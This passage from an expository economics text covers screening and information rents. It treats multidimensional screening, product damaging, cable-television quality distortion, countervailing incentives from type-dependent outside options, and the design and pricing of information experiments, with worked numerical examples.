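With more types, nobody knows in advance which types will be tempted to pose as which others. Rochet and Stole give a general method for finding a buyer's rent. A route starts at the outside option and moves from type to type until it reaches the buyer. Each step adds how much more the next type values the current type's bundle than the current type does. The buyer's rent is the largest total that any route yields. Under single-crossing, the best route always passes through every type in order, and the sum becomes the envelope formula. Without single-crossing, the best route depends on the bundles, which the seller is still choosing, so no virtual value can be calculated beforehand. Rochet and Stole attribute this difficulty to the missing order among types, not to the number of dimensions as such.

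### Rent per dollar of surplus

Yang (2026), in *Screening Frontiers*, keeps buyers in order, so that higher types value every product more, but lets products differ in any way at all. A type's rent then grows at the rate at which the value of its product rises with the type. For a product that the seller could sell on its own, Yang's definitions imply that

virtual value = value × (1 − 1/η)

where η is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one percent. A sale that creates $10 of value costs the seller $2 in rent where the elasticity is 5, and $5 where it is 2. Demand is more elastic when buyers' values lie closer together in proportion, and then a buyer has less to gain by posing as the type below. In the example with one object and values between 0 and 1, the elasticity is exactly 1 at a price of 1/2, which is why the virtual value there is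 zero.

A seller choosing a menu therefore cares about how much surplus each product creates and how elastic the demand for it is. Yang proves that a menu is optimal if its products beat all others on both counts and, among them, more surplus always comes with less elastic demand. A half chance of getting an object halves its value to every buyer and leaves the elasticity of demand unchanged, so the seller does best to leave it off the menu and sell the object outright at a fixed price. For the same reason, damaging a computer program does not raise profit when the damage takes the same proportion of value from every buyer.

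Yang also gives an example of a product with two features, functionality α and design β, each between 0 and 1. A buyer of type t, where t is between 1 and 2, values the product at (α + t)^β. With full design, removing all functionality lowers values from a range of 2 to 3 to a range of 1 to 2, so the ratio of the highest value to the lowest rises from 1.5 to 2. The seller loses surplus and gives up more of each remaining dollar as rent. With full functionality, halving the design feature gives values from about 1.41 to 1.73, a ratio of only 1.22. The best menu therefore keeps full functionality in every version and varies the design.

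The number of buyers of each type affects the prices but not this menu. The theorem is limited, however, because no such set exists for many collections of products. Two demand curves may each be more elastic than the other over part of their range.

### Products that are free to copy

In the standard model, each item has its own production cost. But once a software firm has built its best version, copying it or switching off features costs almost nothing. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) studies a monopolist whose total cost depends only on the highest quality it makes. Efficiency would require giving every buyer that version, since selling a lower-quality one saves no money.

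The monopolist instead sells the top version to all buyers above some type and damaged versions to those below. The top version is also worse than the efficient one, so even the keenest buyers no longer get an efficient product. If the seller improves the top version, it can raise the price only by what the least keen buyer of that version would pay for the improvement, while the benefit to society includes every buyer's gain. With the functions that Dall'Ara and Sartori use in their diagrams, the efficient quality is 1. Solving their equations gives a monopoly quality of about 0.65, with 81 percent of buyers getting the top version and the rest getting damaged ones.

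If a regulator banned damaged versions, a larger share of buyers would get the undamaged product, but the seller would invest even less in it. Competition has a similar mixed effect in the model. Firms choose quality before setting prices, and competition pushes the price of the second-best firm's product to zero. Buyers then get a decent version free, but the best product on the market is worse than a monopolist's would be.

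### Evidence from cable television

Measuring the distortion in a real market is hard because nobody observes the efficient quality. *Monopoly Quality Degradation and Regulation in Cable Television* (Crawford and Shum, 2007) addresses this problem with data on 1,042 American cable systems in 1995, most of them local monopolies. Each system sold one, two or three packages of channels, and each larger package included everything in the smaller ones. This fits the model of a single scale of quality well.

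Crawford and Shum assumed that each cable system chose its menu as Mussa and Rosen's monopolist would, with a cost of q²/2 for quality q. They then inferred the buyer types and qualities that would make the observed prices and market shares the most profitable choice. In the 240 markets with two packages, 61 percent of households bought the larger one, at an average price of $22.69 a month, and 4 percent bought the smaller one, at $12.05. Because so few households bought the smaller package and so many bought the larger one, the model implies a large distortion. Putting these averages into its equations gives a smaller package about 45 percent below its efficient quality.

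Working market by market, Crawford and Shum estimated that quality fell 44.7 percent short of what buyers should have had. In the 72 markets with three packages, the shortfalls for the two smaller packages were 11.1 and 30.3 percent. These are minimum figures because they apply to the least keen buyer of each package, and keener buyers should have had even higher quality.

The method assumes the theory, so it cannot test it. Its equations make every package except the largest worse than efficient, whatever the data, so the estimates measure the size of the distortion only if the model is right. A cruder comparison offers some independent support. In markets with two packages, buyers of the small one paid $1.72 per channel and buyers of the large one paid $1.10. Crawford and Shum also found that the smaller packages were 24.1 percent better where local authorities had registered to regulate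 prices, although registration may partly reflect how much local people cared about cable service.

Later data suggest the opposite. Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum (2019), in *Quality Overprovision in Cable Television Markets*, studied American cable systems between 1997 and 2006 with a more flexible model of what households want. They found that quality was 23 to 55 percent above the social optimum and prices were 33 to 74 percent above it, and that households would have been better off with smaller, cheaper packages. In a 2018 draft of the article, which covers almost 12,000 yearly observations of cable systems, most systems with a single package still offered too little quality, and the excess was concentrated among those with two or three. The difference came from satellite television, which by then offered viewers a larger and often more expensive alternative. When they removed the satellite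 companies from their model, the excess quality almost disappeared.

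## What changes when some buyers have better alternatives than others?

Satellite television gave American cable customers an alternative, which was probably worth most to the households that cared most about television. In the models so far, declining to buy is worth the same to every buyer. If keen buyers have better alternatives, the seller has to offer them a better deal to keep them, and that deal may also attract buyers who have no such alternative.

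Many kinds of buyer differ in how good their alternatives are. Someone buying information can always act on their own best guess instead. Esö and Szentes (2007) note in *The Price of Advice* that a consultant's client can go ahead with a project without advice, and that this option is worth more to an optimistic client. In the labour market, productive workers tend to have better job offers than unproductive ones.

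So far, buyers have gained only by seeming less keen than they are. When keener buyers have better alternatives, a buyer may also gain by seeming keener. Aguirre and Beitia (2014), in *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models*, define countervailing incentives as the case where a person's type determines whether they gain by overstating or understating it.

### Raising the alternative of the keen buyers

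In the earlier market, there are equal numbers of types 3 and 4, and quality q costs the seller q²/2. Type 3 still gets nothing by declining, but type 4 can now gain u dollars elsewhere. The seller knows u but can't tell which buyers have this alternative. Type 4's information rent is their gain from buying minus u.

When u was zero, the best menu was quality 2 at $6 and quality 4 at $14, which gave type 4 a gain of $2. If u is $1, type 4 still accepts this menu, so the seller's profit does not change, but the rent falls from $2 to $1. For any u up to $2, the rent is $2 − u.

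When type 4's alternative, u, is worth more than $2, the seller has to cut the price of the better item to keep type 4. The seller had held the cheap item's quality at 2 because each extra unit would have added $1 to type 4's gain. Now that type 4 has to receive u, the seller can raise that quality to u without giving type 4 any more. With u at $2.50, type 3 buys quality 2.5 for $7.50 and type 4 buys quality 4 for $13.50. Neither keeps a rent above their alternative, and the surplus lost on each type-3 buyer falls from 50 cents to 12.5 cents.

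Once u reaches $3, both qualities are efficient. Type 3 pays $9 for quality 3, and type 4 pays 16 − u for quality 4. Type 4 would gain only $3 from the cheaper item, no more than from their alternative. Type 3 would gain 12 − (16 − u) = u − 4 from the better item, which is positive only when u exceeds $4. When u is between $3 and $4, the seller can therefore leave each buyer with no more than their alternative provides, even without seeing anyone's type.

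When u is above $4, the better item is cheap enough that type 3 wants it. At u = $4.50, quality 4 would sell for $11.50 and give type 3 a gain of 50 cents. The seller can prevent this by raising the item's quality above the efficient level and charging more for it. Type 4 will pay $4 for each extra unit of quality, but type 3 values it at only $3, so each extra unit priced at $4 makes the item $1 less attractive to type 3. Quality 4.5 at $13.50 gives type 3 no gain. The extra half unit costs 12.5 cents more to make than it is worth to type 4, so the seller loses that much surplus on each type-4 buyer.

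At quality 5, a little more quality for type 4 costs $1 per unit more than type 4 will pay, which cancels the $1 per unit saved on type 3. When u is above $5, the seller therefore keeps type 4's quality at 5 and leaves type 3 a rent of u − 5. Only type 3 buyers, who value quality least and have no alternative, now earn an information rent.

At u = $6, for example, the best menu is quality 3 at $8 and quality 5 at $14. Type 4 gains 20 − 14 = $6 from quality 5, the same as elsewhere, and would gain only 12 − 8 = $4 from quality 3. Type 3 gains 9 − 8 = $1 from quality 3 and would also gain 15 − 14 = $1 from quality 5. Both incentive constraints hold, and type 3's now binds instead of type 4's. The seller earns $2.50 on average. If both qualities were efficient, the seller would have to leave type 3 with $2 and would earn $2.25 on average.

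The average profit from serving both types is 8.50 − u in this range. Once u passes $6.25, the seller does better by selling only quality 3 at $9 to type 3, which earns $2.25 on average. A seller who could see types would keep serving type 4 until u reached $8.

| Type 4's alternative, u | Type 3 buys | Type 4 buys | Type 3's rent | Type 4's rent | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | quality 2 at $6 | quality 4 at $14 | $0 | $1 | $5.00 |
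| $2.50 | quality 2.5 at $7.50 | quality 4 at $13.50 | $0 | $0 | $4.94 |
| $3.50 | quality 3 at $9 | quality 4 at $12.50 | $0 | $0 | $4.50 |
| $4.50 | quality 3 at $9 | quality 4.5 at $13.50 | $0 | $0 | $3.94 |
| $6.00 | quality 3 at $8 | quality 5 at $14 | $1 | $0 | $2.50 |
| $7.00 | quality 3 at $9 | nothing | $0 | $0 | $2.25 |

### Which types get no more than their alternative

With many types, a buyer's gain still rises with their type at a rate equal to the quality they buy, as the envelope formula requires. But the value of their alternative may rise with type too. The information rent is the gain minus the value of the alternative, so it grows with type where the quality sold exceeds the rate at which the alternative improves, and shrinks where quality is below that rate. Aguirre and Beitia use this to test for countervailing incentives, which under their assumptions arise exactly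 when the rent at the efficient qualities would switch from rising to falling, or the reverse, at some type inside the range.

Economists first studied this problem in regulation. Lewis and Sappington's *Countervailing Incentives in Agency Problems* (1989) considers a regulated firm that privately knows both its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, and its fixed cost. It assumes that firms with higher marginal costs have lower fixed costs. A firm that overstates its marginal cost can ask for a higher price, but it must also claim a lower fixed cost and so receives less towards it. As Aguirre and Beitia explain, firms with low marginal costs gain by overstating them, while firms with high marginal costs gain by understating them. A firm in between earns no rent, and the regulator gives a range of middle firms the same terms.

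Pooling, where a seller offers different types the same quality, also happens when the middle type earns no rent. The seller wants to lower the quality sold just above the middle to reduce the rents of higher types, and to raise the quality sold just below it to reduce the rents of lower types. Doing both would give less keen buyers a better product than keener ones, which the incentive constraints rule out, so the seller offers them all the same quality.

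Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare (1995), in *On Countervailing Incentives*, show that sellers don't always pool types, meaning give different types the same terms. Whether they do depends on how a person's utility varies with their type. If utility is quasiconcave, meaning it never falls and then rises as the type increases, each type gets different terms. If it is quasiconvex, meaning it never rises and then falls, some types may be pooled. They also study a person whose alternative is highly convex, meaning it improves faster and faster along the range of types. In that case, the two extreme types earn no rent and the middle types keep some.

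Adding a type 5 to the example, with equal numbers of all three types, produces both patterns.

| Alternatives of types 3, 4 and 5 | Type 3 buys | Type 4 buys | Type 5 buys | Rents of types 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0, $0, $6.50 | quality 2 at $6 | quality 4 at $14 | quality 5 at $18.50 | $0, $2, $0 |
| $0, $4.50, $6 | quality 3 at $8.50 | quality 4 at $11.50 | quality 5 at $16.50 | $0.50, $0, $2.50 |
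| $0, $5, $6 | quality 3 at $9 | nothing | quality 5 at $19 | $0, $0, $0 |

In the top row, only type 5 has a good alternative. Type 4 keeps $2 because they could gain that much by buying the cheapest item. Type 5 could gain $6 by buying type 4's item, but they can get $6.50 elsewhere, so the seller doesn't have to give up any money to deter that purchase.

In the middle row, type 4's alternative is nearly as good as type 5's. To keep type 4, the seller has to offer quality 4 for $11.50, and both other types would like to buy it at that price. Raising type 4's quality would reduce type 3's rent but increase type 5's by the same amount, so the seller leaves that quality at the efficient level.

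In the bottom row, type 4's alternative is worth 50 cents more. The seller could still earn $3 on each type-4 buyer, but the price needed to keep them would leave $1 to each type-3 buyer and $3 to each type-5 buyer. The seller therefore drops type 4 and sells to the types on either side.

Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, gives the general theory for alternatives that vary with type. He shows that rents need not rise or fall steadily with type, and that types between the lowest and highest may earn no rent or be left out of trade. He also finds conditions under which every type trades and each gets different terms.

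### A virtual value for any pattern of alternatives

Martimort and Stole (2022), in *Participation constraints in discontinuous adverse selection models*, outline Jullien's method and extend it to sellers whose costs jump. In the notation used here, the virtual value becomes

φ(v) = v − (γ(v) − F(v))/f(v)

where F(v) and f(v) mean the same as before. To see what γ (gamma) is, suppose that every buyer's alternative improves by one dollar. The seller has to leave each buyer a dollar more, and γ(v) is the part of this cost that comes from having to satisfy the participation constraints of types up to v.

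If only the lowest type gets no more than their alternative, γ equals 1 everywhere and the formula is the same as before. If only the highest type gets no more than their alternative, γ is 0 for every lower type. The virtual value is then v + F(v)/f(v), which is higher than the buyer's value, so every type except the lowest gets more than the efficient quality. In intermediate cases, quality is above the efficient level wherever γ(v) is less than F(v).

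The formula is harder to use than Myerson's because γ depends on which participation constraints bind, and that depends on the qualities the seller chooses. Augias and Uhe (2025), in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, describe the usual procedure of guessing which constraints bind, solving the seller's problem on that basis and then checking the guess. They propose working directly with the possible schedules of buyers' gains instead.

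Martimort and Stole apply the method to a monopolist selling a digital service that costs nothing to supply, whose rivals give away a worse version. A buyer of type v values q units at vq − q²/2. Suppose types are spread evenly between 2 and 3 and the rivals' version is worth 40 cents less per unit. Without rivals, the monopolist sells 2v − 3 units to type v, so type 2 gets one unit, and type 3 gets three units and a rent of $2.

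With rivals, buyers with types above 2.6 still buy 2v − 3 units from the monopolist. Buyers with lower types buy v − 0.4 units from the monopolist, the same amount they would have bought from the rivals, and are no better off than if they had switched. Type 2 now gets 1.6 units, closer to the efficient amount of 2. Type 3's total gain rises from $2 to $3.46, but its information rent falls to 8 cents, because it could have gained the other $3.38 by buying from the rivals.

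The pattern is more complicated if the monopolist must build extra capacity to sell anyone more than one unit. In the case Martimort and Stole solve, the monopolist avoids this cost by giving some moderately keen buyers a discount to accept one unit when the rivals would have supplied more. These buyers and some slightly less keen ones gain more than they would from the rivals, but buyers slightly keener or less keen than this group do not.

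### The same problem without different alternatives

Information rents can rise or fall with a buyer's type even when not buying is worth zero to everyone. *Screening with Product Mismatch* (Tan, 2026) studies product lines such as tax-preparation services, where basic software suits a simple return and a full-service expert suits a complicated one. Each buyer has an ideal product and values other products less the further they are from it. More advanced products cost more to supply.

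If buyers differ only in their ideal product, the ones who need basic products earn the rents. The seller gives most of the buyers it serves a closer fit than is efficient and leaves out those who need the most advanced products. If buyers with advanced needs are also willing to pay more, they earn the rents instead. The seller then gives buyers a worse fit than is efficient and leaves out those with the simplest needs. A seller can't tell in advance which type will be worst off, since that depends on which products it assigns.

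### When one price is no longer enough

When buyers' alternatives differ, posting one price may also no longer be the best way to sell a single object. Suppose the object costs the seller nothing, and half of the buyers value it at $2 and the rest at $6. Only the $6 buyers have an alternative, which is worth $2 to them. At a price of $2 everyone buys, and at $4 only the $6 buyers do. Both prices earn an average of $2 per buyer, and no other single price earns more.

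The seller can earn $2.50 by charging $4 for the object and $1 for a half chance of getting it. Buyers who value the object at $2 take the half chance and gain nothing. The others, who value it at $6, would gain 3 − 1 = $2 from the half chance, the same as from buying the object outright and the same as from their alternative. Without that alternative, they would choose the half chance over buying the object for $6. Because the alternative already requires the seller to leave them $2, offering the half chance brings in extra revenue without increasing their gain.

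*Revenue Maximization for Buyers with Costly Participation* (2021) shows that whether a single price is best depends on how the value of a buyer's alternative rises with the buyer's value for the object. A single price is still best if the alternative's value rises more and more slowly, but may not be if it rises faster and faster. Augias and Uhe likewise find that a posted price may not be best when buyers can choose among enough different outside options.

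## Who keeps a rent when the product is information?

Someone who does not buy information acts on their own belief, which works best for those who are already fairly sure of the answer. The buyers who know least therefore gain most from good information, and they usually keep the largest rent when the seller cannot tell who they are.

### What an experiment is worth

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2018), in *The Design and Price of Information*, study a buyer who has to choose an action without knowing the state of the world, meaning the facts that determine which action is best. For example, a lender may have to decide whether to approve a loan. The two states are that the borrower will repay and that the borrower will default. The lender earns 1 for approving a borrower who will repay or refusing one who will default, and 0 otherwise. The lender's private type is the probability θ that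 it gives to repayment, which might come from earlier dealings with the borrower. The seller knows only how θ is distributed among lenders.

The product is an experiment, a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state. The seller's database contains the answer, and passing that answer on costs her nothing, so she can offer full information, which always reveals the state, or any less accurate experiment. She posts a menu, and each lender picks an experiment, pays for it, sees the signal and decides. The price cannot depend on the signal, the lender's decision or what the borrower later does.

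The value of an experiment is the lender's expected payoff with it minus the expected payoff from acting on their own belief. Let π₁ be the probability that the experiment signals repayment when the borrower will repay, and π₂ the probability that it signals default when the borrower will default. For a lender with belief θ, the value is

V = max{θπ₁ + (1 − θ)π₂ − max(θ, 1 − θ), 0}

The first two terms are the chance of a right decision if the lender follows the signals, and max(θ, 1 − θ) is the chance without them. If following the signals would give a lower chance, the lender ignores them and the experiment is worth nothing.

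With full information, π₁ and π₂ are both 1, and the value of the information is min(θ, 1 − θ), the chance that the lender would have made the wrong decision without it. This value is largest for a lender with a belief of 0.5 and zero for one who is already certain.

The table compares full information with an experiment that catches half of the borrowers who will default and never raises a false alarm.

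| Lender's belief θ | Payoff without information | Value of full information | Value of catching half the defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Lenders with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7 would pay the same for full information, but only the second would pay anything for the partial experiment. The first would refuse the loan without information, and would still refuse if no alarm sounded, because their belief would rise only to 0.46. In the standard model of quality, all buyers agree on which product is better, but here they agree only that full information is best. A seller can sometimes use their disagreement about other experiments to leave no buyer a rent.

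### Beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1

Suppose beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the seller offers only full information, at price p. A lender buys if min(θ, 1 − θ) is at least p, so their belief lies between p and 1 − p. The seller earns p(1 − 2p) on average, which is largest at p = 1/4. At that price, lenders with beliefs between 1/4 and 3/4 buy. Their rent is min(θ, 1 − θ) − 1/4, which is zero at both ends and reaches 1/4 at θ = 1/2.

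Averaged over all lenders, full information is worth 1/4, which divides as follows:

- The seller earns 1/8, because half of the lenders pay 1/4.
- Lenders who buy keep 1/16. Their rent averages 1/8, and they make up half of all lenders.
- The remaining 1/16 is lost, because the other lenders do without information that would have been worth 1/8 to them on average and would have cost nothing to supply.

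The proportions match those for a single object with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, because min(θ, 1 − θ) is also spread evenly, between 0 and 1/2. But the lenders who gain nothing are now at both ends of the range of types, because their alternative to buying improves so fast towards each extreme that the participation constraint binds there. The largest rent is in the middle.

The largest rent can go to a lender whose belief is not 0.5. If refusing a borrower who will default is worth 3 and approving one who will repay is still worth 1, full information is worth min(θ, 3(1 − θ)) to a lender with belief θ. This value is largest at θ = 3/4, where the lender is indifferent between approving and refusing. The seller's best price is 3/8, and lenders with beliefs between 3/8 and 7/8 buy. The lender at 3/4 keeps a rent of 3/8, while the lender at 1/2 keeps only 1/8.

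### Buyers who would make the same decision unaided

Suppose there are only two types of lender, with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.8. Both would approve the loan without further information, and Bergemann and colleagues call such types congruent. Full information is worth 0.4 to the less certain lender and 0.2 to the more certain one. The seller can charge 0.2 and sell to both, which leaves the less certain lender a rent of 0.2, or charge 0.4 and sell only to the less certain lender, who then keeps no rent.

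If a share γ of lenders has the belief 0.6, the first policy earns 0.2 and the second earns 0.4γ. The seller therefore stops selling to the more certain lenders once γ exceeds one half. As in the example with quality, this cut-off is the lower value divided by the higher one.

Making the cheap item worse, which paid in that example, does not help here. An experiment that catches a fraction π of the defaults, with no false alarms, is worth 0.4π to the less certain lender and 0.2π to the more certain one. If the seller sells it to the more certain lenders for 0.2π, the price of full information cannot exceed 0.4 − 0.2π, and average revenue is

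0.4γ + π(0.2 − 0.4γ)

This is linear in π, so the best choice is either π = 1, which sells full information to everyone, or π = 0, which sells nothing to the more certain lenders. Like the stripped computer program, the partial experiment does not raise the seller's profit, because it gives both types of lender the same proportion of the full value.

The same reasoning shows that the seller in the uniform example could not have earned more than 1/8. Suppose she could see whether each lender would approve or refuse unaided. Everyone within each group would make the same decision, so she would do best to sell each group full information at a single price, which is 1/4 for both groups. She can charge everyone that price without seeing their group, so no other menu can earn more. The argument works for any distribution of beliefs that is symmetric around 1/2.

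### Why two experiments are enough

Bergemann and colleagues prove that when there are two states and two actions, the seller never needs more than two experiments, one of which fully reveals the state.

A seller can add full information to any menu without losing revenue by offering it in place of the most expensive experiment, at the same price. Every lender values full information at least as much as the experiment it replaces, so those who bought the old experiment still buy. Anyone who switches from another item pays at least as much as before. Some optimal menus leave out full information, but only when certain lenders have already ruled out one of the states. A partial experiment may then give them all the information they still want.

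The limit of two takes more steps to prove. An experiment that produces both kinds of mistake is never worth offering, because the seller can make it more accurate in both states and raise its price by exactly what the improvement is worth to the lenders who follow it. So at least one of π₁ and π₂ is always 1, and the difference q = π₁ − π₂ fully describes the experiment. Full information has q = 0, and no information has q = −1 or q = 1.

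The incentive constraints require that q never falls as the lender's belief θ rises. q goes from −1 for a lender who is sure of default to 1 for a lender who is sure of repayment. By the envelope formula, the lender's rent grows at the rate 1 + q for beliefs below 1/2 and shrinks at the rate 1 − q for beliefs above 1/2. The rent is zero at both extremes, so the total rise equals the total fall, which means q averages zero over all beliefs from 0 to 1.

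The seller now chooses the beliefs at which q steps up and the size of each step. Once she has fixed a type that gets full information, the steps must satisfy three conditions: those from −1 to 0 add up to 1, those from 0 to 1 add up to 1, and q averages zero. If a menu used four steps, she could make some larger and others smaller while still meeting all three conditions. Revenue is linear in the step sizes, so either this change or its reverse would not lower revenue, and she could continue until one step vanished. She therefore needs at most three steps, which take q from −1 to 1 through only two informative levels.

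The second experiment becomes useful when beliefs cluster on both sides of 1/2. Bergemann and colleagues give an example in which many lenders have beliefs near 0.2 or 0.7. The second experiment never signals repayment for a borrower who will default, but it also fails to signal repayment for about 21 percent of those who will repay. It appeals to lenders who expect a default, and it lets the seller charge those near 0.7 more for full information. Lenders with beliefs of up to about 0.55 prefer the second experiment. The lender at 1/2 buys it despite valuing full information more than anyone else, and keeps the highest rent.

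Suppose sales of the partial experiment start at a belief of 0.2. The incentive constraints then give prices of about 0.16 for the partial experiment and 0.27 for full information. The lender with a belief of 1/2 keeps about 0.24 from buying the partial experiment and would keep 0.23 from buying full information. To move this lender to full information, the seller would have to make the partial experiment worse and cheaper, which would lose more revenue from the many lenders near 0.2.

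Real data sellers also offer partial versions. Equifax, the credit bureau, sells lenders a product that monitors borrowers for new debts between loan approval and closing, and the versions differ in how many kinds of bad news they cover. A lender who does not see one kind of warning may approve a bad borrower but will never turn away a good one because of the omission. According to the theory, partial versions should have this kind of one-sided error. Bergemann and colleagues add that none of the data products they describe seems to contain deliberate noise.

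The advice against noise depends on what the buyer's private type describes. In Yang's model, all buyers start out believing that every state is equally likely, but they face different decisions, which the seller can't observe. If the decisions of higher types are less sensitive to the state, the seller does best by selling only full information. If they are more sensitive to it, the best menu consists of experiments that report the truth with some probability and pure noise otherwise.

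### What happens when the buyer has many possible actions

A lender who can only approve or refuse a loan gets no use from information that leaves the decision unchanged, but a buyer who can adjust an action by small amounts can use almost any information. *Selling Information* (Zhong 2016) keeps two states but gives buyers a rich set of actions. Under some conditions on beliefs and payoffs, the best menu then contains a continuum of experiments.

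In Zhong's example, the truth is either 0 or 1, the buyer names a number from 0 to 1, and the loss is the square of the distance between that number and the truth. A buyer who thinks the truth is 1 with probability μ does best to name μ, and loses μ(1 − μ) on average. Full information is worth μ(1 − μ) to this buyer because it removes that loss.

For example, two buyers with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.8 consider the same experiment. When the truth is 0, the experiment reveals it half of the time and otherwise gives the same signal as when the truth is 1.

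| | Value to belief 0.6 | Value to belief 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions, full information | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Two actions, partial experiment | 0.20 (50% of full value) | 0.10 (50%) |
| Any number from 0 to 1, full information | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Any number from 0 to 1, partial experiment | 0.09 (38%) | 0.071 (44%) |

With two actions, the partial experiment gives both buyers the same share of the value they would get from full information. With many actions, it gives a smaller share to the less certain buyer, who is tempted to buy the cheaper item. Offering a worse version can then be profitable, as it was with IBM's slow printer. The difference comes from the number of actions, since both models have two states and buyers who differ only in their beliefs.

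If beliefs are spread evenly, the seller in Zhong's example sells full information to buyers with beliefs between 0.25 and 0.75. Solving the model's equations gives a price of about 0.169 for it. Buyers with beliefs between about 0.18 and 0.25, or between 0.75 and 0.82, get partial experiments that become less informative as the buyer becomes more certain. A buyer with a belief of 0.8 pays about 0.05 for an experiment that, when the truth is 0, reveals it about 38 percent of the time. Buyers with beliefs below about 0.18 or above about 0.82 buy nothing.

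The extra items add less than one percent to revenue here. A seller who offers only full information does best to charge 1/6 and earns 0.0962 per buyer, while a seller who offers the full menu earns 0.0969. The largest rent, which goes to the buyer with a belief of 0.5, falls only from 0.083 to 0.081 with the menu.

Rents depend more on how beliefs are distributed. Zhong shows that in symmetric markets, if more buyers hold firm beliefs, a buyer with any given belief gets an experiment at least as good as before and is at least as well off. The seller has less reason to keep prices high for very uncertain buyers when there are fewer of them.

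In other markets, selling only full information can cost the seller much more. Bergemann, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Is Selling Complete Information (Approximately) Optimal?*, prove that a menu of n experiments never earns more than n times what full information earns alone. At least one of the n items must bring in at least 1/n of the revenue. If the seller replaces the whole menu with full information at that item's price, everyone who bought the item will still buy. With two states and two actions, full information therefore earns at least half of the maximum.

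With more actions, the guarantee weakens in proportion to their number. For any number of actions, there are payoffs and beliefs for which selling only full information earns a small fraction of the maximum, and the size of the best menu grows at least in proportion to the number of actions. In these extreme cases, every buyer is almost certain of one state to begin with. With three states and three actions, the gap between full information and the best menu can also grow with the number of types, but selling only full information is optimal if beliefs are spread evenly.

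### Buyers who bring their own data

A lender who buys a report on one applicant already has a view of that applicant, but a lender who buys records of past loans to improve a scoring model does not yet know which applicants will come. The second lender's private type is how often the current model makes each kind of mistake. Huang, Zhao and Zhong study the sale of such records in *Selling Training Data* (2024, latest version November 2026). *Selling supplemental information* (2025) likewise models a buyer who makes frequent decisions and whose private type is the signal they own.

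Huang and colleagues use the example of companies that buy labelled data to improve a classifier that blocks harmful responses from an AI system. Safe and harmful responses are equally common. Company A's classifier blocks 20 percent of safe responses and lets through 40 percent of harmful ones. Company B's blocks 16 percent of safe responses and lets through 44 percent of harmful ones. Both classifiers are therefore right 70 percent of the time. Company C is a third type. The seller can offer data that corrects a chosen share of each kind of mistake.

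If companies had to use the new data in the way the seller recommends, the seller's best menu would have three items. A would pay 0.10 for data that corrects some of both kinds of mistake. B would pay 0.26 for data that corrects 55 percent of wrongly blocked responses and every harmful one that gets through. C would pay 0.35 for full information. A, B and C make up 2.5, 37.5 and 60 percent of buyers, so the seller would earn an average of 0.31 per buyer.

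But A can buy B's data and adjust its own classifier to let everything through. The classifier is then right only 50 percent of the time, but its only mistakes are letting harmful responses through, and B's data corrects all of them. A ends up with no mistakes and a payoff of 1 − 0.26 = 0.74, compared with 0.70 from its own item. Once the seller allows for such adjustments, her best option is to sell full information to all three at 0.30. Her revenue falls by only 0.01, and C pays 0.05 less for the same data.

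The freedom to adjust also determines who keeps a rent. A company whose data is useless can let everything through, block everything or toss a coin, and can switch freely between these policies. All such companies must therefore keep the same rent, and no company keeps a larger one.

A better-informed company can always ignore its own classifier and behave like one with useless data, which sets a minimum for its rent. Suppose companies with useless data would get 0.5 without buying and keep a rent of 0.2, for a total payoff of 0.7. A company whose classifier is right 60 percent of the time could copy them and also get 0.7. It would get 0.6 without buying, so the seller has to leave it a rent of at least 0.1. Selling full information at a price of 0.3 gives every type exactly its minimum rent.

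Huang and colleagues prove that this single price is optimal if the distribution of error rates satisfies a condition similar to regularity. Under this condition, the seller gains by cutting the rents of better-informed companies to their minimum. The same condition does not guarantee that a single bundle price is optimal for two ordinary goods, because their buyers cannot change their own type in this way.

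The condition holds when all possible pairs of error rates are equally likely. The best price for full information is then about 0.29, and two thirds of companies buy. Full information is worth 1/3 to the average company. The seller gets 58 percent of that value, buyers keep 23 percent as rent, and 19 percent is lost because the companies with the most accurate classifiers do not buy.

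## When can a seller tailor information so that no buyer keeps a rent?

A seller can leave every buyer without a rent if she can offer each one information priced at exactly what it is worth to that buyer, and no other buyer values that information above its price. Selling full information at a single price rarely achieves this, because some buyers value it more than others. Tailored information may achieve it, because buyers also value partial information differently, and some need different information altogether.

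### Two lenders who would act differently

Suppose again that a lender gains 1 from a right decision and nothing from a wrong one. A pessimistic lender puts the probability of repayment at 0.2 and would refuse the loan without more information. An optimistic lender puts it at 0.7 and would approve the loan. Full information is worth 0.2 to the pessimist and 0.3 to the optimist. At a price of 0.2, both buy and the optimist keeps a rent of 0.1. At a price of 0.3, only the optimist buys.

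Bergemann and colleagues work out a menu for these two beliefs that leaves neither lender a rent. It offers full information for 0.30 and a partial experiment for 0.16. The partial experiment always signals default when the borrower will default. When the borrower will repay, it signals repayment with probability 4/5 and otherwise wrongly signals default.

Without the experiment, the pessimist would refuse everyone and the optimist would approve everyone. The partial experiment lets the pessimist approve four fifths of the good borrowers. The pessimist expects a good borrower with probability 0.2, so the experiment is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For the optimist, it prevents a bad loan with probability 0.3 but leads to refusing a good borrower with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so it is also worth 0.3 − 0.14 = 0.16. The table gives each lender's gain from each choice.

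| | Full information at 0.30 | Partial experiment at 0.16 | Buying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist (belief 0.2) | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 | 0.16 − 0.16 = 0 | 0 |
| Optimist (belief 0.7) | 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 | 0.16 − 0.16 = 0 | 0 |

Both participation constraints and the optimist's incentive constraint hold with equality, and the pessimist strictly prefers the partial experiment to full information. By the usual convention, the optimist breaks the tie in the seller's favour.

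The menu works because the two lenders disagree about how many good borrowers there are. Each extra percentage point of false alarms lowers the optimist's expected payoff by 0.007 but the pessimist's by only 0.002. Making the experiment worse did not help the seller with the earlier lenders at 0.6 and 0.8, because both would approve the loan without it.

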